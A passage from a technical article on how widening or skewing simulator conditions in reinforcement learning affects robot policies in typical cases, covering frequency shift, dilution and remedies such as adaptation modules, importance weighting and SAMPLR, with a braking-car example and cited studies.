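regret(π, θ) = max over π' of J(π', θ) − J(π, θ).

With the earlier penalty of 1,000 for a crash, a policy that always brakes at 25.5 metres has the following regrets:

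| Grip | Lowest possible penalty | Penalty from braking at 25.5 m | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Choosing the world with the greatest regret trains the agent on the solvable icy road rather than the impossible one. Unnecessary caution also adds to regret. If the car brakes at 204 metres on every road, its greatest regret is 17.8, because it wastes time when the road is dry.

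Nobody knows the best possible return for a complicated robot, so PAIRED estimates it by training a second agent on the same worlds. A third network designs the worlds, and its reward is the estimated regret, which is the second agent's return minus the first agent's. It is therefore rewarded for designing worlds that the second agent can solve and the first cannot yet. The estimate fails when neither agent has learned to handle a solvable world. If both cars crash at a grip of 0.1, the estimated regret is zero, just as it is at 0.05.

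Yu and colleagues (2026) tackled the problem more directly in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, Feasibility-Guided Exploration, looks for the largest set of conditions in which one policy can always stay safe, and trains the policy on that set at the same time. In one of their examples, which resembles the braking car, one car follows another, the weather limits how hard the follower can brake, and some combinations of weather and closing speed make a collision unavoidable.

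The method relies on an asymmetry in the evidence. If the simulator has no randomness, a single safe run proves that a condition is survivable. A crash proves nothing, because a better policy might have avoided it. So and colleagues therefore keep a record of every condition that any policy has survived during training, and combine it with the results of the current policy. A classifier learns to estimate

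q(θ) = [αp(θ) + (1 − α)s(θ)ρ(θ)] / [αp(θ) + (1 − α)ρ(θ)].

Here p(θ) is the probability of drawing θ from the record of survived conditions, ρ(θ) is the probability of drawing it for a new test, s(θ) is the current policy's chance of surviving it, and α sets how much weight the record gets. An impossible condition never enters the record and always ends in failure, so q is zero. If an earlier policy survived an icy road where the current one always crashes, and p and ρ are equal for that road, then q equals α. With α at 0.9, the classifier still classifies the road as survivable, and the policy gets more practice on it.

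Training uses conditions from the original distribution, conditions that no policy has yet survived, and conditions that an earlier policy survived but the current one handles badly. The second group keeps the search from stopping too early, and the third prevents forgetting. In simulated tests with difficult starting conditions, So and colleagues report that their policies stayed safe in over 50 per cent more conditions than policies from the best existing method.

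The method makes some demanding assumptions. Its policy receives the true parameters, whereas the policy in the braking example is not given the car's grip. In a simulator with random noise, one safe run could be luck, so it would no longer prove that a condition is reliably survivable. The objective covers only safety, so it does not penalise a car for braking hundreds of metres too early.

Whether a condition is survivable also depends on where the episode begins. At a grip of 0.05, a car that detects an obstacle 250 metres ahead cannot stop in time from 20 metres per second, but it can from 15.7. If every training episode starts at 20, the condition looks unsurvivable and the designers may remove it. If episodes start earlier and include some warning of ice, such as a low road temperature, the agent can learn to slow down before the obstacle comes into view.

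## How exaggeration can worsen behaviour in typical cases

A policy that handles every condition in a widened simulator may still perform worse in typical conditions than a policy trained only on those. Engineers usually call this loss conservatism, though some distinguish two problems. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, warns that a very wide range can make a policy overcautious even on the nominal robot, and can also make training unnecessarily difficult. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction.

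Training can also worsen behaviour if every condition is realistic but some occur too often or too rarely. A car may brake too early on a dry road because it cannot distinguish the road from an icy one, because ice was far too common in training, or because it trained too little on dry roads. Each cause needs a different correction, but the early braking looks the same in all three cases.

### One action for many worlds

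The braking car cannot sense grip, so it has to use the same braking point at every grip level in its training range. If that range extends down to 0.2 and collisions carry a heavy penalty, the car brakes about 76 metres too early on a dry road. More training would not change this, because no later braking point is safe across the whole range. Braking this early is reasonable on a road that sometimes freezes, but unnecessary on an indoor track.

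Racing drones face a similar compromise. Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, trained networks to fly two quadcopters, a 3-inch and a 5-inch model, around a figure-eight track with seven gates. They estimated each drone's parameters from flight data, then trained policies with no variation or with variation of up to 10, 20 or 30 per cent. They also trained a general policy on parameter ranges that included both drones. None of these policies had a memory or received the drone's parameters. The reward measured progress towards the next gate, with penalties for fast rotation and crashes. The table gives average rewards over 1,000 runs in each drone's unvaried simulator and over three real flights.

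| Variation in training | 3-inch, simulated | Simulated crashes | 3-inch, real | 5-inch, simulated | Simulated crashes | 5-inch, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.6 | 0.6% | 8.1 | 99.4 | 2.0% | 13.0 |
| 10% | 77.6 | 0.3% | 59.7 | 92.8 | 1.5% | 72.2 |
| 20% | 69.0 | 0.0% | 55.6 | 88.3 | 0.3% | 71.3 |
| 30% | 60.0 | 0.0% | 53.6 | 74.0 | 0.1% | 62.9 |
| General policy | 64.7 | 5.4% | 49.3 | 76.8 | 1.2% | 61.1 |

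As the variation grew from 0 to 30 per cent, the simulated drones earned less reward and crashed less. The smaller drone's average speed fell from about 8.8 to 6.9 metres per second. This is consistent with a compromise between speed and safety, since a drone whose motors may be weaker than estimated has to keep some thrust in reserve. However, every policy trained for the same 100 million steps, so the lower reward and speed may also be partly due to the task being harder to learn.

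In real flights, drones trained without variation passed only 5 to 13 gates, compared with 38 to 47 for those trained with 10 per cent variation. Increasing the variation from 10 to 30 per cent lowered the real-flight reward by 10 per cent on the smaller drone and 13 per cent on the larger. Testing in a nominal simulator therefore overstates how much moderate variation harms performance, because the real drone never exactly matches the nominal one. Ferede and colleagues do not report how accurate their parameter estimates were, so it is unclear whether 30 per cent exceeded the real uncertainty.

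The general policy scored higher in simulation than the policies trained with 30 per cent variation, even though its training ranges covered two very different drones. One possible reason is that its simulator kept the four motors of each drone similar. The 30 per cent variation changed each motor's effect separately, so some simulated drones would have pulled hard to one side. The width of a range is therefore a poor guide to how much training on it lowers performance.

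### Frequency shift

Let h stand for everything the car has observed so far. By Bayes' rule, the probability of condition θ given h is proportional to

p̂(θ) × P(h | θ) in reality, and to w(θ) × p̂(θ) × P(h | θ) in training,

where w(θ) is again the ratio by which the designers exaggerate that condition. Training therefore distorts what each observation implies, even if it adds no new conditions.

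Suppose ice occurs in 0.05 per cent of real stops but in half of training stops. A warning sign stands on 80 per cent of icy roads and 10 per cent of dry ones, both in reality and in the simulator. Among a million real stops, 400 are icy with a sign and 99,950 are dry with a sign, so the chance of ice given a sign is 0.4 per cent. Among a million training stops, the numbers are 400,000 and 50,000, so the chance is 89 per cent.

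| Observation | Chance of ice in reality | Chance of ice in training |
|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | 0.40% | 89% |
| No sign | 0.01% | 18% |

With the earlier penalties of 1,000 for a crash and 0.1 for each metre of needless braking, braking early lowers the average penalty only if the chance of ice exceeds 0.76 per cent. In training the chance is always higher than this, so the agent learns to brake at 102 metres on every road and gains nothing from using the sign. On real roads the chance never exceeds 0.76 per cent, with or without a sign, and the agent's average penalty is about 7.65 per stop, compared with 0.5 for a car that always brakes late.

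A higher crash penalty would justify the caution. The car should brake early when it detects a sign if the penalty is above about 1,900, and everywhere if it is above about 69,000. Simulating ice in half of all stops affects the decision to brake early as much as keeping the real frequency and raising the crash penalty from 1,000 to about 2 million. Designers who consider a crash that serious may accept the result, but those who chose one half only to give the agent enough practice on ice have given crashes more weight than they intended.

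*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) analyses this problem for training curricula. It shows that a shift in frequency does not change the best policy if training includes every real condition and the agent's observations identify the present one with certainty. Only one θ in the formula above is then possible, so its weight w no longer matters. For example, once the car has measured the grip with a brake test, the best action does not depend on how often ice occurred in training. The frequency can still affect whether the agent learns to make the test.

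In one experiment by Jiang and colleagues, an agent crossed a series of rooms and then had to eat either an apple or a banana, without knowing which was correct. The apple was correct 70 per cent of the time and earned a reward of 3, while the banana was correct 30 per cent of the time and earned 10. Always choosing the banana therefore earned 3.0 on average, compared with 2.1 for the apple. If the apple were correct in more than 77 per cent of training episodes, the agent would wrongly learn to choose it, even though every episode was realistic. The curriculum the researchers tested kept changing how often the apple was correct, and its agent did worse than one trained at the real frequency throughout.

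In their driving experiment, a simulated racing car met patches of invisible black ice, which covered about 6 per cent of the track on average. A curriculum chose tracks on which the agent seemed to have most to gain. In one version it could also choose the ice, and in the other the ice kept its real frequency. On Formula 1 layouts with realistic ice, the first version scored 543 and the second 618, with standard errors of 21 and 6 over ten training runs. This is good evidence that training with the wrong frequencies makes typical driving worse. But the curriculum had made ice rarer, probably because clear tracks offer larger returns and so larger apparent gains, so the experiment does not demonstrate the overcautious driving that too much ice should cause.

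As with dry-road grip, uniform sampling can change how often different conditions appear in training, even when designers do not mean to exaggerate. *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that this could severely reduce a laser system's day-to-day performance, even if the designers know the true limits of its parameters.

### Dilution

A wider range also gives the agent less practice in each part of it. If the simulator draws grip uniformly between 0.1 and 0.9, only a quarter of the stops have grip above 0.7. When several parameters vary over wider ranges, the share of stops near any given combination of values shrinks much faster.

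Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent comparison of how widely to vary the simulator during training, in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*. They trained three algorithms (PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2) on 18 simulated tasks, such as walking, balancing a pole and spinning an object with a finger. For each task, they used either no variation or one of four increasingly wide ranges for mass, damping, motor strength, friction and the length of the robot's parts. They then tested the policies on two sets of 15 worlds, one close to normal and one further from it.

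If the simulator draws the five parameters independently, their published ranges imply the following shares of practice near normal conditions:

| Training width | Range of mass (normal = 1) | Draws with all five parameters in the near-normal range | Includes the shifted tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.85–1.15 | 100% | no |
| Moderate | 0.80–1.20 | 15% | partly |
| Broad | 0.70–1.30 | 2.7% | yes |
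| Extensive | 0.50–1.80 | 0.16% | yes |

With the extensive range, only about one episode in 600 is close to normal in every respect. The agent loses less practice than this suggests, because much of what it learns in one world also applies in similar ones.

In the near-normal tests, agents trained with narrow variation often did better than those trained with none, but widening the range further could reduce the gain. In the shifted tests, agents trained on the broad and extensive ranges did not consistently beat those trained on narrower ones, even though the wider ranges included every test world. On the finger-spinning task, agents trained on the narrow range did well with all three algorithms, although the shifted tests lay outside that range. Covering the test conditions in training was therefore not enough, because the policy also had to become competent in them. Variation also brought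 some large gains, such as when SAC learned to stand and walk, but no algorithm handled variation consistently better than the others.

Hamed and colleagues attribute the losses to a harder learning problem and less concentrated experience, but they did not test this explanation. The policies did not receive the simulator parameters, so some of the loss may have come from having to choose one action to suit many parameter values. All the tests were in simulation, and the results come from only the best training run in each setting.

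Choosing the best run tends to favour methods whose results vary widely, so it could hide occasional failures when agents are trained on a wide range of conditions. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) found widely varying results when it randomized over a full range of conditions. On one task with a simulated four-legged robot, the normalised worst-case score was −0.43 ± 0.96 across training runs. This score measures performance in the hardest conditions, but a designer who can do only one or two training runs would face the same kind of uncertainty about the result.

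### Too narrow and too wide on a humanoid robot

In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) compared three ranges of simulator variability for TOCABI, a humanoid robot 1.8 metres tall that weighs about 100 kilograms. The mass of each body part varied by up to 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and the delay could reach 5, 10 or 15 milliseconds. Friction and the motors' properties also varied more in the wider ranges. The researchers trained the policies in one simulator and tested them in a second simulator set to the nominal values.

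| Training range | Typical error in forward speed |
|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.345 m/s |
| Intermediate | 0.201 m/s |
| Wide | 0.265 m/s |

The wide range gave an error about a third larger than the intermediate range did, and the narrow range gave a larger error still. The two simulators compute motion and contact differently, and the narrow range may not have prepared the policy for that difference. Sideways speed and turning hardly changed between the three ranges, so an average over all movements would have hidden most of the effect.

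Cha and colleagues attribute the loss in performance from the wide range to conservative behaviour. Their comparison cannot show whether this or dilution was the cause, and they do not say how many training runs it includes. Their policy also had a memory, so it could have inferred some of the robot's properties from recent motion instead of compromising between their possible values.

### When width costs nothing

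Widening a range need not harm performance in typical cases. In the braking example, the best braking point does not depend on the car's mass, so the designers could vary the mass widely without forcing the policy to compromise. The only possible harm would be dilution, which longer training could remove.

The riderless bicycle comes close to this case, since it reached similar simulated speeds with and without randomization. On the easiest trails, the two randomized policies that Jenelten and colleagues tested were slightly faster, at 2.58 and 2.74 metres per second, compared with 2.41 for the policy trained without variation, although randomization may have slightly reduced survival. The speed difference could be due to chance, but disturbances may also have kept the agent from settling on a poor way of riding. That would fit the result for the simulated cheetah, which ran faster after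 training against an adversary.

One navigation policy handled a much more varied set of robots with almost no loss of performance. *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization* (2026) compared a single policy for many camera layouts with specialists each trained on one layout. The general policy had a collision rate 2 per cent higher and a success rate 2 per cent lower. The specialists had trained until they stopped improving, so undertraining does not explain the small gap. The general policy also performed about as well as a specialised design from earlier work, in a test that included that design's original forward-facing camera.

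The method converts readings from different cameras into a common geometric form. An obstacle two metres ahead then looks much the same whichever camera detects it, and the robot should steer around it similarly. The policy doesn't have to infer which camera layout it has or learn a separate behaviour for each one.

On the humanoid, Cha and colleagues also tested a more disruptive kind of training. A network with random weights disturbed each joint by up to 50 newton-metres and pushed the body with up to 80 newtons, in ways that depended on the robot's movement. Only half of the simulated robots received these disturbances. In the nominal test, the resulting policies had smaller errors than conventional randomization in three of the four kinds of movement:

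| Movement | Conventional randomization | Random disturbances for half the robots |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards | 0.201 m/s | 0.134 m/s |
| Backwards | 0.330 m/s | 0.141 m/s |
| Sideways | 0.323 m/s | 0.228 m/s |
| Turning | 0.193 rad/s | 0.203 rad/s |

The disturbed policies were also more robust. In a separate simulated test with varied robots, they succeeded in 99.7 per cent of runs, compared with 94.1 per cent for the comparison policies. A more robust policy can therefore be more accurate in typical cases too. The comparison did not include a policy trained without any variation, so the disturbances may still have worsened typical behaviour somewhat. Cha and colleagues had to leave half of the robots undisturbed for the policy to learn a proper gait, which suggests that disturbing all of them would have made typical behaviour much worse.

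### Telling the causes apart

An experimenter can estimate each cause by training four policies and comparing their returns J in typical cases:

- S, a specialist, trains only on typical conditions.
- I, an informed policy, trains on the exaggerated distribution and receives the true parameters.
- R trains on the same range as I, but at real frequencies and without receiving the parameters.
- U trains on the exaggerated distribution without receiving the parameters.

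The total loss is then

J(S) − J(U) = [J(S) − J(I)] + [J(I) − J(R)] + [J(R) − J(U)].

The difference between S and I measures dilution. An informed policy is given the identity of its world, so its best action requires no compromise between worlds and does not depend on their frequencies. If it still does worse than the specialist, it has not learned well enough. The difference between I and R measures the loss from using one action for many worlds, and the difference between R and U measures the effect of frequency shift.

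For the car, suppose again that ice occurs in 0.05 per cent of real stops and half of training stops, this time without warning signs. With perfect training, the penalties on a dry road are:

| Crash penalty | S | I | R | U | Cause of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.65 | frequency shift |
| 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 7.65 | 7.65 | one action for many worlds |

Agent U brakes at 102 metres in both rows. This is a mistake caused by the exaggerated frequency of ice when the crash penalty is lower, but it is the best a car without a grip sensor can do when the penalty is higher. If agent I braked at 35 metres on a dry road because it had practised too little on dry roads, its penalty would be 0.95, and that part of the loss would be dilution.

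The method is approximate, because dilution does not affect all the policies equally. R encounters ice in one episode in 2,000, so it may fail to learn early braking even where this is the right choice. It would then look good on dry roads, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute U's caution to frequency shift. Testing R on ice would reveal the problem. Longer training is another check, since it should reduce dilution but cannot remove a loss that even the best policy would incur.

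*Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (2026) uses most of this design. It compares specialists with two general policies for drones of many shapes, and one of the general policies receives a description of the drone. This comparison can separate the effect of missing information from the effect of difficulty in learning, but it has no policy like R, so it cannot isolate the effect of frequency shift.

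Ferede and colleagues similarly gave the general policy for their racing drones each drone's true parameters, and in other versions its recent actions or states. None of these additions clearly improved the average reward across the randomized drones. Taken at face value, this means that the general policy's losses did not come from a lack of information and probably came from dilution. But the researchers did not expect this result, and they suspect that the training may have been too short or the parameters badly represented. A policy also has to learn how to use extra information, so dilution can hide the benefit of having it.

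The network was probably large enough, with about 10,000 parameters in three layers of 64 units. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, used a network with memory and only 2,084 parameters to fly ten real quadrotors weighing between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms. They trained 1,000 specialists, each on one simulated drone, then trained the small network to imitate them. Following a path is usually less demanding than racing, so the two projects are not directly comparable. Still, the small network's success suggests that how a policy trains on varied drones can matter more than the size of its network.

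## Ways to keep performance in typical cases

The remedy for needlessly early braking depends on its cause. If the car brakes early because it must choose one action for many possible levels of grip, it needs more information about the grip. If the cause is frequency shift, the training objective should reflect how often each condition really occurs. If the cause is dilution, the car needs more practice on dry roads or an easier learning problem.

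### Rapid Motor Adaptation

A policy with memory can infer the current conditions, but it is hard to train because the agent has to learn to recognise the conditions and to act in them at the same time. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) separated these two tasks with a method called Rapid Motor Adaptation, which they tested on the A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kilograms.

In the first phase, the policy trains with the true conditions. A list e of 17 numbers describes the load and its position, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground. One network, f, compresses this list into eight numbers, and the policy π uses them together with the robot's state x and its previous action:

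z = f(e) and a = π(x, previous action, z).

Reinforcement learning trains both networks together, so z comes to contain whatever helps the robot choose its actions.

The real robot has no access to e, so in the second phase another network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate z from the last half second of states and actions. The simulator supplies the correct z, so supervised learning can minimise the squared difference between the estimate and the true value. The simulated robot walks with the module's estimates while it collects the data, starting from an untrained module. If it walked with the true values, the data would contain only good walking, and the module would not learn how to estimate z after a stumble.

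The module does not need to recover the real parameters. In the braking model, for example, an estimate of the product of grip and gravity is enough. Kumar and colleagues compared their method with several alternatives in simulation:

| Policy | Success | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization, no information about conditions | 62.4% | 1.13 m |
| Estimates the physical parameters themselves | 56.5% | 1.17 m |
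| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% | 1.34 m |
| Receives the true conditions | 76.2% | 1.35 m |

The results are averages over three training runs, with 1,000 episodes for each. Adaptation recovered about four-fifths of the success that the randomized policy lost by not knowing the conditions. However, the tests covered a slightly wider range of conditions than training did, and the conditions often changed during an episode, so the results are only indirect evidence about typical cases.

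Giving the policy a longer history did not work as well. When Kumar and colleagues trained a single network on the raw history, the robot walked unnaturally and performed poorly in simulation. But the recurrent network in the puck experiment succeeded with one phase of training, so two phases are not always necessary.

The first phase can use imitation learning instead of reinforcement learning. In *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust, Adaptive Policies using Tube MPC-Guided Data Augmentation*, Zhao, Tagliabue and How (2023) trained a drone policy to imitate a planner that knew the simulated drone's parameters, then trained an adaptation module in the same way as before. Training took about 1.3 hours. The drone stayed within 6.1 centimetres of its path on average in winds 36 per cent stronger than any in training, though only in simulation.

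### GRAM

An adaptation module is reliable only when the recent history resembles the histories it was trained on. *GRAM* (Queeney, Cai and colleagues, 2024) adds a way to detect unfamiliar conditions and a robust behaviour to fall back on.

Their module also receives random numbers as an input. The robot runs it eight times on the same history with different random numbers and obtains eight estimates of z. Training rewards agreement with the true z whatever the random numbers are, so the estimates agree closely for familiar histories but can differ widely for unfamiliar ones. If m is their mean and v their total variance, the policy receives

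z = αm + (1 − α)z_robust, where α = exp(−β max(v − δ, 0)).

When the variance is at most δ, α is 1 and the policy adapts as usual. As the variance rises, α falls towards zero and the policy relies more on z_robust, a fixed value reserved for robust behaviour. Queeney and colleagues set δ so that α is 1 in 90 per cent of familiar moments. They set β so that α has fallen to 0.01 at the 99th percentile of variance, so the robot relies almost entirely on robust behaviour in about 1 per cent of familiar moments.

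During training, some simulated robots receive the correct z and practise under moderate variation, while others receive z_robust and an adversary pushes them 5 per cent of the time. A single network therefore learns both behaviours. Queeney and colleagues trained the policy on flat ground with up to 3 kilograms of added weight. They then tested it in familiar conditions, moderately unfamiliar ones (such as a 6-kilogram load) and very unfamiliar ones (such as a 9-kilogram load), with 1 as a perfect score.

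| Training method | Familiar | Moderately unfamiliar | Very unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation only | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Domain randomization | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Adversarial training only | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

GRAM kept most of the benefit of adversarial training and avoided most of the performance loss it causes in familiar conditions. Tests on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, gave similar results in difficult conditions. The robot had to walk six metres with a 9-kilogram load, over a slippery surface, or up a ramp and onto foam. GRAM succeeded in all 15 trials, adversarial training in 12 and adaptation alone in 2. The adversarially trained robot had learned a wide, cautious gait, and it failed by getting stuck.

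In four easier real-world scenarios, all three policies always reached the goal. GRAM took 8.2 seconds on average, adversarial training 8.7 and adaptation alone 9.4. Adaptation alone was the slowest even under nominal conditions, although it had scored best in the familiar simulator. Queeney and colleagues attribute this to the gap between simulation and reality, which the moderate training ranges did not prepare that policy for. Conditions that seem typical to designers can therefore be unfamiliar to the policy.

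How well the fallback works depends on the adversary that trained it. Training with pushes prepared this robot well for loads and slippery ground, but Queeney and colleagues warn that it may fail in extreme conditions unlike those pushes.

### When adaptation comes too late

Adaptation requires evidence of the present conditions and enough time to act on it. Kumar and colleagues covered their robot's feet in plastic and made it cross an oily sheet. In one recorded trial, the robot began to slip after about two seconds, and the module's estimate changed only after that, but the robot still had time to recover. It crossed successfully in 90 per cent of runs. It succeeded in 70 per cent of runs on the stairs of a hiking trail, where sudden falls on the way down sometimes left it unable to recover.

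The braking car may have no chance to recover. Suppose it tests its brakes 210 metres from the obstacle and measures a grip of 0.8, but the last 30 metres of the road are icy, with a grip of 0.2. It starts to brake 25.5 metres from the obstacle and detects the ice almost immediately. Stopping on the ice takes 102 metres, so the car hits the obstacle at 17.3 metres per second even with the brakes fully on.

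Some conditions don't affect the observations until it is too late. In the simple braking model, a car that isn't braking moves the same way on asphalt and ice, so no network can distinguish the two from the car's motion. GRAM's fallback would not help either. Low variance among its estimates means only that the recent history resembles training, which can be true on a dangerous road, so the policy would continue as usual.

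In these cases, the designers need to provide the information earlier. A thermometer or a warning sign could alert the car to possible ice before it has to brake, and Kumar and colleagues suggest adding a camera to their robot for the same reason. The car could also drive more slowly until it has tested the road. If none of this is possible, the car has to be somewhat conservative in typical cases to be safe on ice.

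### Importance weighting

Frequency shift needs a different remedy. Designers can simulate ice often and then count each icy episode for less, a technique called importance weighting. The weight of condition θ is p̂(θ)/ρ(θ), its estimated real frequency divided by its frequency in training. The weighted average return is then

E over θ ~ ρ of [ (p̂(θ)/ρ(θ)) J(π, θ) ] = E over θ ~ p̂ of [ J(π, θ) ],

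because the training frequency ρ cancels. The training distribution has to include every condition that can really occur.

Suppose again that ice occurs in 0.05 per cent of real stops and half of training stops. The weights are

0.0005/0.5 = 0.001 for ice and 0.9995/0.5 = 1.999 for dry roads.

With weighting, half the episodes still show ice, but the objective reflects how often ice really occurs. If the crash penalty is 1,000, the average penalty without weights is 500 for late braking and 3.8 for early braking. With weights, the averages are 0.5 and 7.6, so training correctly favors late braking.

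Weighting can also make a warning sign useful again. Suppose the crash penalty is 20,000 and a sign appears on 80 per cent of icy roads and 10 per cent of dry ones. Without weights, the agent learns to brake early on every road, and its average real penalty is 7.65. With weights, the best policy is to brake early only when there is a sign, which lowers the average to 2.76.

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, used these weights to estimate the expected return of a fixed policy. They considered events that happen whatever the agent does, such as a failed link in a computer network, and assumed that the designers could change how often the simulator produced them. Their method adjusts this frequency in each state according to how much the rare events contribute to the return:

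simulated frequency = T/(T + U).

T is the size of rare events' contribution at their real frequency, and U is the size of normal events' contribution. If the car always brakes late, its whole penalty comes from crashes on ice, so the method simulates ice almost every time. If it always brakes early, its whole penalty comes from dry roads, so the method hardly ever simulates ice.

The frequency needs to follow the policy because a poorly chosen frequency makes the estimate less precise. In the braking example, simulating ice half the time cuts the number of episodes needed to estimate the penalty of late braking by a factor of about 2,000. For early braking, it increases the number by the same factor, because the weighted penalty jumps randomly between 0 and 15.3. Designers can avoid this problem in this example by simulating equal numbers of icy and dry roads in every batch instead of choosing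 each road at random. The problem is harder to avoid when a rare event can start at any step. If each of ten steps has an even chance of ice, a run that stays dry has a weight of 1.999¹⁰, or about 1,000, and a few such runs can dominate the estimate.

Frank and colleagues only evaluated a given policy, but Ciosek and Whiteson (2016) introduced a method for improving one, called OFFER. It learns which conditions to simulate so that the estimated direction of improvement varies as little as possible, then weights the results to reflect how often each condition really occurs. They proved that the method converges to a policy that no small change can improve. In their tests, it did much better than existing methods of the same type when rare events mattered.

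Weighting makes a policy only as safe as its reward justifies. With a crash penalty of 1,000 and no warning signs, the weighted car brakes late on every road and crashes on every icy one, or about 500 times in a million stops. Designers who exaggerated ice to prevent these crashes would lose that protection.

### SAMPLR

Importance weighting reduces the influence of everything that happens in an icy episode, including what the car does after it has detected the ice. Those later actions don't need to be downweighted, because the frequency of ice in training no longer matters once the car can tell from braking how much grip it has.

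Jiang and colleagues proposed a more selective correction, called SAMPLR, for curricula that choose difficult training worlds. A simple alternative is to exclude the hidden condition from the curriculum and always draw it at its real frequency. They found that the alternative works well when the condition affects only the final reward, as in the choice between an apple and a banana. But an agent learning to drive would then get very little practice on ice.

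SAMPLR lets the curriculum choose an icy road but changes what the agent learns from each step:

1. The agent drives on the chosen road and builds up a history of observations and actions.
2. A belief model calculates how likely each possible current state is, given this history and the real frequencies.
3. The simulator draws one state from these probabilities, resets to it and applies the agent's action.
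4. The agent learns from the resulting reward and next state instead of those on the chosen road.

For example, the curriculum might choose an icy road with a warning sign. The real chance of ice given a sign is 0.4 per cent, so 996 out of 1,000 updates at this point use a dry road. The agent correctly learns that braking early usually wastes time. If it tests the brakes and finds ice, the belief model assigns almost all the probability to ice, and the later updates use the icy road at full weight. The agent therefore practises often on ice without learning to expect it everywhere.

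Jiang and colleagues proved that if training finds the best policy for this corrected objective, that policy is also optimal at real frequencies for every history that can arise in training. They report that SAMPLR learned robust policies in two test domains where an uncorrected curriculum failed. The method needs a simulator that can reset to any chosen state and an accurate belief model. Such a model is easy to calculate for two kinds of road but much harder for a robot with dozens of uncertain parameters and noisy sensors.

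Both importance weighting and SAMPLR depend on knowing the real frequencies. If the designers believe that ice occurs in 0.05 per cent of stops but it occurs in 1 per cent, both methods will train the agent to brake late. At the real frequency, the average penalty is 10 for late braking and 7.6 for early braking, so an agent trained on exaggerated ice without correction would do better, because it would brake early. Jiang and colleagues suggest estimating unknown frequencies from samples during training, but measuring the frequency of an event that happens once in 2,000 stops takes many real stops.

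### Reserving practice for ordinary conditions

Dilution can occur even if the objective is correct, because a widened simulator may rarely produce typical conditions. The simplest remedy is to guarantee them a share λ of the training episodes:

ρ(θ) = λρ_typical(θ) + (1 − λ)ρ_wide(θ).

In the comparison by Hamed and colleagues, only about one episode in 600 from the widest training range was close to normal in every respect. Reserving 20 per cent of training episodes for near-normal conditions would raise this to about one in five and leave the rest for the wide range. Lee similarly recommends keeping some easier cases as a curriculum adds harder ones, so that the policy does not forget what it learned earlier. HORIZON's retention check also guards against this by rejecting an expansion that damages earlier skill.

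Queeney and colleagues also combined ordinary and adversarial practice. In GRAM, each simulated robot switches between the two, so one episode can contain both. When they instead limited each episode to one kind, the score in familiar conditions stayed at 0.92, but the score in very unfamiliar conditions fell from 0.58 to 0.46. Switching may have let the robot practice recovering from positions the adversary had put it in.

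A guaranteed share cannot correct the other two causes. Suppose half of the episodes outside that share have ice and the penalty for a crash is 1,000. A car that cannot sense grip will keep braking early until about 98.5 per cent of episodes are reserved for dry roads, by which point the designers have almost stopped exaggerating.

### Adding a model-based controller

Designers can also make the learning problem smaller. Engineers often have a conventional controller, calculated from a nominal model, that already works well in ordinary conditions. The agent can then learn a correction to the controller's command:

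total command = controller's command + learned correction.

*Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this idea on a model of a car's powertrain, the parts that carry force from the engine to the wheels. Play between the gears makes the car shake when the driving force changes suddenly. In training, the masses, damping and amount of play varied by up to 50 per cent. The table gives the tracking error (lower is better), averaged over five training runs for the learned policies.

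| Test | Controller alone | Learned policy alone | Controller with learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 0.589 | 0.979 | 0.796 |
| 100 random models | 0.646 | 0.950 | 0.700 |
| 256 extreme models | 1.670 | 1.478 | 1.091 |
| Real test bench, normal play | 0.263 | 0.400 | 0.234 |
| Real test bench, 50% more play | 0.369 | 0.546 | 0.361 |

Combining the learned policy with the controller removed nearly half of the policy's extra error on the nominal model, but the combination was still 35 per cent worse there than the controller alone. The combination helped mainly in extreme conditions, where the controller alone sometimes did very badly. On the real test bench, the combination's error was 11 per cent lower than the controller's with normal play, but only 2 per cent lower with more play. The combination was never worse than the controller on the real machine, so the nominal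 simulator again overstated how much varied training harms performance.

Designers can also limit the size of the correction. For the powertrain, the researchers derived a bound on how far the system could eventually deviate, and this bound grows in proportion to the largest allowed correction. The proof assumes that the difference between the model and the real machine stays bounded, which the researchers justify only for the normal operating region.

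A tight limit protects ordinary behaviour but restricts what the agent can do in an emergency. Suppose the car's controller brakes 25.5 metres from the obstacle, and the agent can brake at most 10 metres earlier. The agent then wastes at most 10 metres on a dry road, but it cannot stop in time if the grip is below about 0.57.

### Measure first, then randomize

Some engineers would avoid much of the problem by measuring the machine before deciding how widely to vary the simulator. Lee argues in his lecture notes that, to keep agents from becoming needlessly cautious, designers should first identify the dynamics that matter for the task as accurately as practical. They should then randomize around the remaining uncertainty, using plausible ranges and realistic links between parameters.

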